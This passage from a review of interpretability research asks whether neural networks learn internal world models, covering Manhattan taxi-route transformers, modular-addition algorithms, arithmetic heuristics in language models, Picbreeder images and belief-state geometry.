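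Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can create one whenever the activations contain a direction that separates the inputs clearly enough and another that controls the output. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions. As a deliberately absurd example, they found a map for a small Pythia model that makes the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Researchers had, by contrast, seriously proposed the carry hypothesis. It also fits poorly with Feucht and colleagues' finding that the same model adds numbers on circles, a method that may not need a separate carry.

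Another approach is to report how complex a map has to be before it scores well. The largest Pythia model in the experiment, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the recipient task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start, but one- and two-layer maps did so only later in training. Training made the variable easier to extract, which the eight-layer map's score alone would not have shown. Researchers who use maps and those who use probes both lack a principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies. Some set a strict limit in advance. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, defines a representation using linear maps that cannot make a vector longer.

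Geiger and colleagues would choose the map according to what the explanation is for. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm under any map, however contrived, because the map gives a researcher real control over the outputs. But they think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs, or after more training. The map that fails on unfamiliar names doesn't support such predictions. They contrast it with work by Huang and colleagues, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task.

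This reply seems the most promising because it turns a dispute about definitions into something researchers can test. But the parasite carry shows that the test has to be demanding. It worked on new sums of the same kind, yet the model could add almost as well without it, which revealed the problem. A convincing claim about a mechanism therefore needs evidence that editing the variable has the right effect and that the network depends on the variable in normal use.

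### Several explanations for one network

Even a good map may not identify a single algorithm. An unusual way to add three numbers is to compute a + b − c and then add 2c. The intermediate result is 0 for (1, 2, 3) and 2 for (4, 5, 7), so copying the 2 into the first run should give 2 + 6 = 8. In the two-neuron network, a linear map can separate a + b − c from c, and the swap does give 8. The network therefore passes the test for both this algorithm and (a + b) + c, with a simple map in each case.

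Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that such cases are common, at least in networks small enough to search exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, they trained small networks on simple logical functions and listed all the candidate explanations. Several circuits (parts of the network that account for its behaviour) could each reproduce the outputs of a single network, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the same network under interventions, and some algorithms matched more than one part of a network. Large models can't be searched exhaustively, so a researcher who finds one convincing explanation usually can't tell how many others would have passed the same tests.

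A stricter definition, constructive abstraction, removes some of the alternatives. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that matching effects under interventions don't by themselves show where the network represents each variable. Constructive abstraction adds this information by assigning each variable in the algorithm its own separate group of neurons. The two-neuron network fails this requirement for a + b because both neurons contain that sum, so the stricter definition would reject both the strange algorithm and the natural one.

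Having several explanations matters less if they all make the same predictions. Both algorithms for the two-neuron network give the right sum for every input, so someone who only wants to know whether the network adds correctly can use either. The choice between them would matter more to someone who planned to edit the network, because changing "the intermediate result" means something different in each algorithm.

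### When does a match count as a representation?

One popular theory in philosophy holds that a structure inside a system represents something outside it partly because the relations within the two correspond. On a city map, for example, places that are close together on paper are close together on the ground. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that such correspondences are everywhere. Distances in the activity of a frog's brain could happen to match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy, but nobody would say that the frog represents the asteroids.

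Most defenders of the theory therefore require the system to exploit the correspondence. Artiga (2026) uses the name structuralism for the view that a structure is a representation because the system uses the correspondence to accomplish a task. Williams, building on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, divides exploitation into two conditions. The first, causal sensitivity, means that later processing responds to the relations within the structure. Shea's example of a failure is the colour of neurons, because slight differences in hue could match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to them. The second, success relevance, means that the system does better at its task when the match is closer.

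Llama doesn't use its circle of months to answer the questions that Feucht and colleagues asked, so the circle fails the first condition for those questions. Rats provide a more successful example. Cells in a rat's hippocampus are active at particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. According to several models of navigation, the rat uses the links between these cells to plan a short route, so less accurate links would lead to worse routes.

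Interventions on a language model can test causal sensitivity. Williams discusses an experiment in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that a model answers questions about capitals partly by adding a particular vector to its activations. They extracted the vector from a question about Poland and added it when the model was processing other countries, which tended to shift the answer from the country to its capital. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so the relation between country and capital can't be the whole mechanism.

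Success relevance is harder to establish because it depends on what the task is. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków, but almost everyone kept writing "Warsaw". A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but would correctly predict the next word people were likely to write. The first stage of a language model's training rewards only this kind of prediction. Later training on human ratings can reward true answers, which gives a stronger reason to say the model's task concerns the world.

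The Othello network avoids this difficulty. In its synthetic training games, every legal move was equally likely, so the best possible prediction was exactly the set of legal moves, which the board determines. Editing the network's internal version of the board made its predictions fit the altered position, which showed that the later layers respond to that version. By contrast, when a language model's activations match the layout of real places, a probe can't show whether the model relies on a correspondence with geography or with the way people write about it.

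## Did a network trained on taxi rides learn the map of Manhattan?

Vafa and colleagues (2024) applied the compression and distinction tests most thoroughly to transformers that give taxi directions in Manhattan. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map, although almost every turn the networks predicted was legal. In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues analysed the activations of one of these networks and concluded that it contains a highly accurate map. The two groups largely agree about what the network does but disagree about how to interpret its mistakes.

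### The 2024 experiment

Vafa and colleagues took records of taxi rides from early 2014 and matched each pickup and drop-off to the nearest intersection. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, where a street is a one-way link between two intersections, so a two-way block counts twice. Each street has one of eight compass labels, such as N or SW, and no intersection has two exits with the same label. A ride is a list of tokens giving the origin, the destination, each turn and a final "end". A state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination, so there are about 21 million states.

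They built three training sets and trained a separate transformer on each:

- **Shortest paths** contains the shortest route for each recorded trip, 2.9 million routes in all.
- **Noisy shortest paths** adds random delays to the streets, as traffic would, and finds the quickest route under 50 different traffic patterns. This gives 31 million routes.
- **Random walks** starts at a random intersection and takes random legal turns for up to 100 steps. It has 91 million routes, and the last intersection counts as the destination.

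On new trips, between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes were valid. The shortest-path network found the true shortest route 97% of the time. The other results were much less even:

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred next turn is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
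| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, 1% random detours | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% random detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% random detours | 0% | 0% | 74% |

(The first row is rounded, and no network was perfect.)

The two networks trained on shortest paths fail almost every test except the first two. The random-walk network is much harder to judge. It distinguishes different states almost perfectly, and its routes stay valid under detours until the detours replace most of its turns. When the researchers forced it to take the legal turn it rated lowest, 51% of its routes were still valid at a 75% detour rate. It fails mainly at compression. Half the time, it did not allow the same continuations after two routes to the same state.

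That score depends heavily on the cut-off below which a move counts as rejected. With a cut-off of 0.01% instead of 1%, the random-walk network scores 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on distinction precision and 0.97 on recall. An even lower cut-off raises compression to 0.99 but lowers recall to 0.11, because the network then accepts almost anything. Vafa and colleagues conclude that every network is incoherent at every cut-off. This is strictly true, since none has a perfect score on all three measures, but at 0.01% the random-walk network comes fairly close. The other two networks score between 0.29 and 0.36 on all three measures.

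### The reconstructed map

The most striking evidence against the random-walk network was a map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from 6,400 of its routes between random pairs of intersections. Their algorithm uses real streets for as long as a route is legal. At an illegal turn, it adds a made-up street, with its endpoint chosen so that as much of the remaining route as possible works. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that headed east, and others that would need flyovers.

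A network with a perfect map might still occasionally output a wrong turn. To test this explanation, the researchers randomly changed turns in correct routes, at the same rate as the network's own errors. The map drawn from these routes looked much more like Manhattan than the one drawn from the network's routes, so they rejected the explanation.

However, this control covers only one kind of mistake, a single wrong turn in an otherwise correct route, which one short false street can repair. A driver with a perfect map could also be wrong about her position, thinking she is three blocks east of where she really is. All her later turns would then fit the wrong place, and an algorithm that reconstructed the map from her route would have to draw some very odd streets. Beckmann and colleagues do not discuss the control, but their results suggest that many of the network's errors are of this second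 kind.

### Inside the random-walk network

Beckmann and colleagues first looked for a feature for each intersection, a direction in the activations that marks the taxi's presence there. They averaged the activations over many visits to the intersection and subtracted the average over all intersections. They then read the taxi's position in a new ride by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the activations in that ride. At layer 18 of the network's 48, this gave the right answer at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

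They then changed the encoded position to see whether the network used it. Suppose intersections X and T are each one move from the same destination, but in different directions. When the taxi reached X, the researchers subtracted X's feature from the activations and added T's. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network's next move was the one that leads from T to the destination. This never happened without the edit, and happened in only 8% of cases when they used the features of random intersections. For 94% of the intersections they could test across the whole map, the edit worked in most of the cases they tried.

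The researchers also tested whether the network had learned how streets connect intersections. In one test, they inserted an intersection's feature into otherwise averaged activations, gave the network a move such as "N", and checked which intersection's feature grew most. This was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%. In a second test, they trained a linear probe for each compass direction to predict which intersection a move would lead to. For intersections left out of the probes' training, 89.2% of predictions were right, including those for moves the taxi did not make.

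The steering result is the stronger evidence, because the network has to compute where the move leads. But the two tests sometimes give different results. In two smaller random-walk networks that navigate better, the correct intersection was among the top five in the steering test only 40% and 17% of the time, while the probes were right 82% and 95% of the time. Beckmann and colleagues prefer the probes. They suspect that the steering test is too artificial, because it supplies one earlier position and the network normally uses several. This is plausible but untested. For the network in dispute, however, both tests support the same conclusion.

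When the researchers erased the network's position information from earlier points in rides of about 30 moves, they could read the current intersection only 15% of the time, down from 99.8%. Accuracy rose to 92% when they kept the last six positions. The network therefore updates a running estimate of where the taxi is, much as a finite automaton updates its state.

The network also represents the direction from the taxi to its destination, as an angle in a two-dimensional part of the activations. Beckmann and colleagues call this the goal compass. When they set the angle themselves, the taxi travelled in roughly the chosen direction, with a median error of 18 degrees over up to 12 moves. The network's ability to make legal moves is partly separate from its ability to reach a destination, because when they removed the compass, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of the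 longest trips that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%.

### How the network loses the taxi's position

The map has 4,516 measured intersection features, but the residual stream has only 1,600 dimensions, and 90% of the variation between the features lies in 244 of those dimensions. The features therefore have to overlap. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it means that activating one feature partly activates others.

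The overlap between two features is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose the network encodes the true intersection with a strength of 500, and another intersection's feature overlaps with it by 0.65. The reading for the other intersection is then 0.65 × 500 = 325, which is 175 below the true one. If the strength drops to 240, the gap shrinks to 84. Noise that adds 100 to the wrong reading leaves the true intersection strongest at 500, but makes the wrong one strongest at 240. A drop this large is realistic, since Beckmann and colleagues measured a median strength of 244 in one common type of failure.

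The signal is weakest when the taxi has made many moves but is still far from its destination, which rarely happens in training. Random walks tend to double back, so a typical training ride starts only nine moves from its destination, compared with 32 for the routes used to reconstruct the map. The researchers looked at states where the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. These made up 0.1% of states in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the test rides, but accounted for 57% of the illegal moves in the test rides.

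They tested this explanation with interventions. Weakening the signal and adding noise in healthy states caused illegal moves. Removing the noise just before an illegal move cut the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

Overlap is only part of the explanation. In the researchers' classification, interference from other intersections' features is clearest in about half of the illegal moves. In another 29%, the true signal had become very weak and its strongest competitor hardly overlapped with it. Under adversarial detours, that share was 49%. The weak signal seems to be the more general cause, and overlap between features makes it more harmful.

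### Grouping by legal moves

Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar features, so the network's errors do less damage than they would if the features overlapped at random. Beckmann and colleagues call this arrangement affordance packing. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their exact sets of legal moves. For 91% of intersections, the feature was closer to its own group's average than to any other group's.

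Mistaking one intersection for another can't make the next move illegal if both have the same exits, such as north and east. In the errors that the network recovered from, the true and mistaken intersections typically had the same legal moves. In one type of error that led to an illegal move, they typically shared only a third. A harmless error also gives the network time to correct itself using earlier positions. In the test rides, the wrong intersection was strongest at 1.5% of steps, and the network recovered within five moves in 68% of cases. The researchers did not rearrange the features to see whether illegal moves became more common, so the protective effect is inferred from these patterns.

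In their 2025 work on Othello and the corridor, Vafa and colleagues treated a similar tendency as a weakness. The Manhattan network shows that this kind of grouping can coexist with a detailed map, and it may also be a stage in learning one. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller network through training. After 1,500 steps, its features gave the exact set of legal moves for 87% of intersections but could reliably identify only 9% of the intersections themselves. By the end of training, both figures were about 99%.

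### What the compression score measured

Position errors late in a ride also account for much of the poor compression score. Beckmann and colleagues found that even when a pair of routes failed the compression test, the activations gave the correct intersection at the end of both routes, so the errors start in the continuations.

The test samples 30 continuations for each pair, each running to the end of the ride. For the most distant destinations, the median continuation had 85 moves, so passing required about 2,500 moves, all of them acceptable. Illegal moves rose from 0.06 per thousand for the nearest destinations to 9.18 per thousand for the farthest. The test therefore largely measured how reliably the network completes a long and unusual ride, and much less whether it treats the two routes as leading to the same place.

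The reanalysis undermines the inference from illegal moves to an incoherent internal map, but it does not make the 2024 score wrong. Vafa and colleagues defined recovery in terms of outputs, and under that definition a network that makes an illegal move 80 turns later has not recovered the automaton.

Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the network fails only because it loses track of its position. They supplied the position by adding the correct intersection's feature after every move. The test used adversarial detours at the 75% rate.

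| Test | Unedited network | Position supplied | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Detour rides that reach the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression precision | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The edit prevents most illegal moves in ordinary test rides, but more than a quarter of detour rides still fail, even though the network receives the correct position after every turn. A stronger edit, or one at several layers, might prevent more failures. But on this evidence, position errors explain only a minority of the detour failures, and some of the rest must come from errors in route planning or in ending the ride.

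Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have replied to the reanalysis, but they warned in their 2025 paper that a network's internal mechanisms may not reflect how it behaves on new data. The Manhattan network is a good example, because its map is accurate but its behaviour gets worse in situations that were rare in training. The detour score is therefore a better guide than the map to how well the network would give directions on a day of road closures.

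Better training helps with some of these problems. Teoh and colleagues trained a narrower network on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. With random detours at the 75% rate, 85% of its routes were valid, and adding their new training objective raised this to 95%. They tested only destinations within 50 moves, so that failures of long-range planning would not be mistaken for errors in the map. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the original tests on the network without the new objective, 77.5% of adversarial detour rides succeeded, up from 63.1% for the larger network. The narrower network also lost the taxi's position about a third as often as the larger one. Yet its compression score was 0.523, almost the same as the larger network's 0.524, so the 0.65 that Teoh and colleagues reported is probably due in large part to the nearer destinations.

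### The shortest-path networks

The reanalysis is much less favourable to the other two networks from 2024. Beckmann and colleagues put all three through the same internal tests:

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where editing the position usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
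| Next intersection predicted correctly by a probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections whose exact legal moves are readable | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Median error when steering the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

Both shortest-path networks have a usable representation of the direction to the goal, but no reliable representation of most intersections or streets. Consistent with this, they fail as soon as a few detours take them off their planned route. The original conclusion therefore largely holds for these networks.

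The 12.7% figure is far below the 2024 probe's 91% accuracy on the same network, partly because the two figures measure different things. The probe's accuracy is the share of moments in rides when it correctly identified the current intersection, so a busy intersection counts many times. The 2026 figure is the share of intersections that pass a threshold. If a method were right 85% of the time at every intersection, its accuracy would be 85%, but no intersection would reach a 90% threshold.

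The methods of reading the position also differ. A trained probe can use whatever combination of activations works best, whereas the 2026 method uses simple averages. When Beckmann and colleagues tried both on the shortest-path network, the probe was right 92.3% of the time and the averages 53.9%. This network therefore does contain information about the taxi's position, which makes 12.7% look worse than it is. But using the probe's directions to change the position worked in only 20.5% of cases, compared with 35.5% for the averages, so the high probe score is weak evidence that the network uses a map.

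Longer training on shortest paths does not seem to help much. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) trained networks on these routes for 30 passes, some of them also to predict several turns ahead. Probes could read the position 93% to 97% of the time, but compression stayed between 0.11 and 0.14. With 1% detours, at most 73% of the routes succeeded.

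The kind of route in the training data probably matters most. The noisy shortest-path network has a far worse map than the random-walk network, even though it is the same size and processed more training tokens (about 8.4 billion compared with 4.7 billion, counting repeats). A random walk regularly takes the taxi away from its destination and back, so the network has to predict legal turns from all sorts of positions. Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so a network trained only on them gets little practice in tracking the taxi's position after one.

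## In what ways do learned representations depart from the structure of the domain?

The random-walk network in Manhattan has a fairly complete street map, and many of its illegal moves happen because overlapping features make it lose track of the taxi's position. Other networks give correct answers using internal structures that resemble their domain much less. A network may use an unexpected algorithm, apply many narrow rules in place of a general one, or store one regularity in several unrelated pieces. It may also represent what an observer could infer about the domain's state, which can differ from the state itself. Some of these departures are errors and others are sensible, and they lead to different expectations about how a network will handle unfamiliar inputs.

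### Clocks and pizzas

In modular addition, numbers wrap around after a fixed limit p. On a clock face p is 12, so 8 + 6 = 2. The obvious method is to count six steps forward from 8, but many networks trained on this task use angles instead.

Each hour on a clock is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Adding the angles gives 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, which is the position of 2. A network stores each number as a point on the circle, with the cosine and sine of its angle as coordinates. It can find the coordinates of the sum using identities such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. These require multiplying a quantity from one number by a quantity from the other, which attention makes possible. Neel Nanda and colleagues described this algorithm in small transformers in 2023.

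In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called it the clock algorithm and described another, the pizza algorithm, which starts by averaging the two points. The midpoint between 8 and 6 is at 210 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, or 60, so the answer is again 2. Averaging needs no multiplication, and ReLU neurons can approximate the doubling because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running every possible input, and *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explained it as a form of numerical integration.

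The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a circle of 12 numbers, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, which has no angle, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the two sums are different. The experiments used p = 59, so no two numbers were exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still gave a weak signal. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders (on one, 0 and 1 are 17 places apart). A pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. A clock network needed only three circles to get every sum right.

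Both complete networks solved the task perfectly, so the difference is harmless to someone who only wants sums. It matters if part of the network is damaged or noisy. A pizza network with one circle fails on pairs a certain distance apart, while the clock network's accuracy doesn't depend on that distance.

Which algorithm a network learned depended on its design. Stronger attention favoured the clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched to it. These algorithms are the best understood, but they may not be the most common. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for transformers with two to four layers.

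### Do networks converge?

If small changes in design lead to different algorithms, an explanation of one network may not apply to the next. But the Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Minyoung Huh and colleagues in 2024, holds that networks trained on different data and tasks are moving towards a shared representation of the world. A more modest idea, often called universality, is that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. The clock and pizza algorithms looked like a counterexample even to universality.

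In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the counterexample is mistaken. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs: one with ordinary attention (supposedly clocks), one with constant attention (supposedly pizzas), and two with no attention. They treated each neuron in the first MLP layer as the sum of two waves, one for each input number. They proved that if both waves peak at the same number in every neuron, the layer's activations for one circle form the flat disc of the pizza algorithm. If the two peaks are unrelated, the activations form a torus (the surface of a doughnut), which records each number's angle separately, and neither case produces the clock algorithm.

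The peaks nearly coincided in three of the four designs, including both with attention. The exception, a design that keeps the two inputs separate until the first layer, produced a torus. The supposed clocks and pizzas differed by only about 0.02 on a measure that is 0 when two distributions of peaks are identical. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also examined the network that the 2023 study had presented as a clock. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the group of neurons they plotted, and the points formed the disc characteristic of a pizza.

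*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives one description of both types, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. In the pizza network, for example, one group of neurons responds similarly to numbers about four apart, because its wave repeats every 59/15 = 3.93 steps. This group can only narrow the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates. Other groups have different spacings, so only the correct answer fits all of the groups.

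This is good evidence that the clock isn't a separate mechanism in these networks, but some differences between them remain. Zhong and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how little the score for the correct answer depends on the distance between the inputs, and the values for their two example networks were 0.17 and 0.85. Whether the designs "converge" also depends on how coarse the comparison is. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the torus and the disc as one family because flattening the torus in the right way produces the disc. All of this concerns one arithmetic task, so it is weak evidence about whether large models trained on text and images come to share a representation of the world.

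### The number helix

A circle suits modular arithmetic, which wraps around, but Llama-3.1-8B also uses circles for ordinary addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the same four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, in Llama, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They describe each number from 0 to 99 by its size and its two coordinates on each circle, nine quantities in all. They call the structure a helix because a point that moves along a line while going round a circle traces one. For 36 + 59, adding six tenths of a turn to nine tenths on the period-10 circle leads to 5, the last digit of the sum. The same addition on the period-100 circle leads to 95.

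The experiment tested whether the models use this structure by running a sum with the wrong first number, patching in activations for the right one, and measuring how much the score for the right answer rose. The table compares three versions of the patch in GPT-J: the model's real activations, the values given by the helix formula, and the nine dimensions in which the activations vary most.

| Task | Real activations | Helix | Nine main dimensions |
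|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix contains most of what GPT-J needs to add and subtract. On the other three tasks, the helix does worse than the nine main dimensions, so the model must represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

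In GPT-J, attention heads in layers 9 to 14 move the helices for the two addends to the last token of the prompt, MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the answer, and later layers convert it into an output token. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices. Later work on modular addition makes that label look doubtful.

The circles are probably efficient, since ten positions on a circle are much easier to tell apart than a hundred on a line, where a little noise could turn 95 into 94. Preliminary tests suggest that GPT-J would add considerably less accurately if it used only the line. The helix doesn't necessarily extend to larger numbers, though, because GPT-J's representation changes abruptly at 100. A researcher who had studied only two-digit numbers could not safely predict how the model handles three-digit ones.

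### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied some of the same models neuron by neuron and concluded instead that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is a narrow rule that slightly raises the scores of certain answers, and the model gives the answer with the highest total.

Llama-3-8B computes 226 − 68 by combining several rules. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other rules depend on whether the first number is even or which range it falls in, so no single neuron has to compute 158.

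The researchers first used patching to find the neurons that matter. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for the model to answer correctly. Across 16 layers, that is 3,200 neurons for each of the four basic operations. An automatic procedure matched 91% of them to at least one type of rule. It counted a match when the inputs that most activated a neuron overlapped sufficiently with the inputs the rule should cover.

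The researchers then switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. On questions that the rule covered, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, more than it fell on other questions. Switching off neurons from several relevant rules at once reduced accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they tested.

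The helix and the bag of heuristics may describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 responds to one position on the circle with period 10, and a neuron that responds to a range of answers responds to a stretch of the line or of a large circle. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with values from a helix-based formula, the model kept about 75% of its performance. So the model could be using the heuristics to read and combine helices. Nikankin and colleagues would probably agree in part, since they regard earlier findings of wave-like number features as correct but incomplete.

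The two descriptions suggest different patterns of error. A faulty carrying procedure fails on a recognisable class of sums, as Quirke and Barez's one-layer network did with long carries. A vote among many rules fails wherever support for the right answer is weak, and those cases may have nothing obvious in common. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones. Slightly more rules applied to the questions the model got wrong, though they had suspected that too few did, but those rules gave slightly less support to the right answer.

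The bag of heuristics works, though imperfectly, for numbers within the range its rules cover. Outside that range, a rule about results between 150 and 180 doesn't help, whereas carrying works for numbers of any length. The study covered only models that represent a number such as 226 as one token, and models that process digits as separate tokens may work differently.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis that makes a similar claim about the Othello network. The analysis found that the network uses many local rules to update its board after each move. When a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. The rule ignores the colours of the discs, so it is sometimes wrong, and other rules have to correct it.

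Kumar and colleagues consider this a poor foundation for learning anything new. Nikankin and colleagues are less worried about board games, where they think heuristics are enough to predict legal moves reliably. The size of the domain probably explains much of the disagreement. A large enough set of rules can cover every square and line on an Othello board, but no finite set of range rules can cover addition, because there is no largest number.

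### One image, two networks

Kumar and colleagues think that narrow rules are a symptom of a wider problem, which they call fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if it stores one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. For instance, changing a person's hair colour in an entangled image generator might also change the leaves in the background. They hypothesise that training a network towards a fixed objective by gradient descent tends to produce both faults.

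Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A small network drew each image by computing each pixel's colour from its position. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose the parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the networks' weights and occasionally added neurons. One lineage eventually produced a skull with two nearly symmetrical halves.

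The researchers rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a copy of this layout random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two images look identical.

Because the networks take only pixel positions as input, the activation of any neuron can also be drawn as an image. In the evolved network, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers and persist, and some neurons correspond to the eyes or the mouth. The trained network's internal patterns look like a disorderly patchwork, with no symmetry until the last layer.

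To see how much this matters when the network changes, the researchers gradually varied one weight and redrew the image each time. In the evolved network, one such sweep changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink, while the rest of the face stays intact. In the trained network, sweeps distort the skull and destroy its symmetry. The researchers chose these examples to show both networks at their best, and published the full set. They found the same contrast for two other images, and also when they changed many weights at once in random directions.

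The experiment proves that networks with the same outputs can be very different inside. It is much weaker evidence about large models, because the networks are tiny and each was fitted to a single image. The training data included every pixel position, so the trained network had no missing pixels to predict and would not have benefited from representing the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues accept that the domain is a toy one, and they suggest that a network trained on many skulls might learn a unified representation of symmetry.

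The comparison also favours the evolved network because of how it was selected. Visitors chose among altered copies of earlier networks, so lineages whose small changes produced attractive images were more likely to survive. Weight sweeps test almost exactly this property, which the gradient training did not reward.

The evidence from large models consists mostly of uneven behaviour. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 made no such mistake. Kumar and colleagues argue that the newer model may have the same fractured structure but better coverage. That is possible, but it means that correct answers can't count as evidence against fracture, so testing for it requires looking inside the models. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric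 Intelligence II*, gives a theoretical reason to expect fracture but leaves experiments for later work. Different internal structures can fit the same observations and still respond differently when someone edits them, so training on observations alone does little to favour an unfractured structure.

A fractured representation does not harm the finished skull image, but it is expected to cause problems when a network has to learn or change something. If a model does arithmetic in one way for calculus and in another way for physics, an improvement to one won't carry over to the other. On unfamiliar inputs, such a model will probably fail at some things it can do elsewhere, particularly where training examples are sparse.

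### Beliefs about a hidden state

The tests on Othello and taxi routes used domains where the moves so far determine the state. In many domains the state is partly hidden, and an observer can at best assign a probability to each possible state. These probabilities together are called a belief state.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a machine that outputs 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. It has three states, depending on which of these comes next. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point begins with a probability of 1/3 for each. Suppose the first digit is 1. It was certain to appear if the machine was due to output 1, but had only an even chance if the digit was random. The first explanation is therefore twice as likely, and the observer should give a probability of 2/3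 to the random digit coming next. The same reasoning gives the rest of the table:

| Digits seen | 0 is next | 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance of seeing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Three of the rows give the same chance of seeing a 1, although the beliefs behind them differ. A network that kept only its next-digit prediction would treat these situations alike and make worse predictions later, so a network has to track the beliefs to predict well throughout.

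With three states, each belief is a point in a triangle. The corners represent certainty, and the other points represent degrees of doubt. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on another three-state machine, whose possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They fitted a linear map from the network's 64-dimensional activations to the triangle, and the mapped points formed the fractal. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre, so fitting the map could not have produced the fractal on its own.

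A further experiment used a machine that outputs two random digits, followed by a 1 if they differ and a 0 if they match. It gives rise to 36 different beliefs, many with the same prediction for the next digit. The distances between beliefs closely matched the distances between the network's representations of them (R² of 0.95), while distances between next-digit predictions matched much less well (R² of 0.31). This structure appeared only when the activations of all the layers were combined, so probing one layer at a time can miss it.

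A system that has to predict a domain it can't fully observe should track beliefs about the domain's state, so this departure isn't an error. In a game where everything is visible, the belief matches the board state, which fits the results for Othello. But when part of the state is hidden, two sequences that end in the same state should have different representations if they give the observer different evidence. A test that required one representation per state would wrongly count this as a failure.

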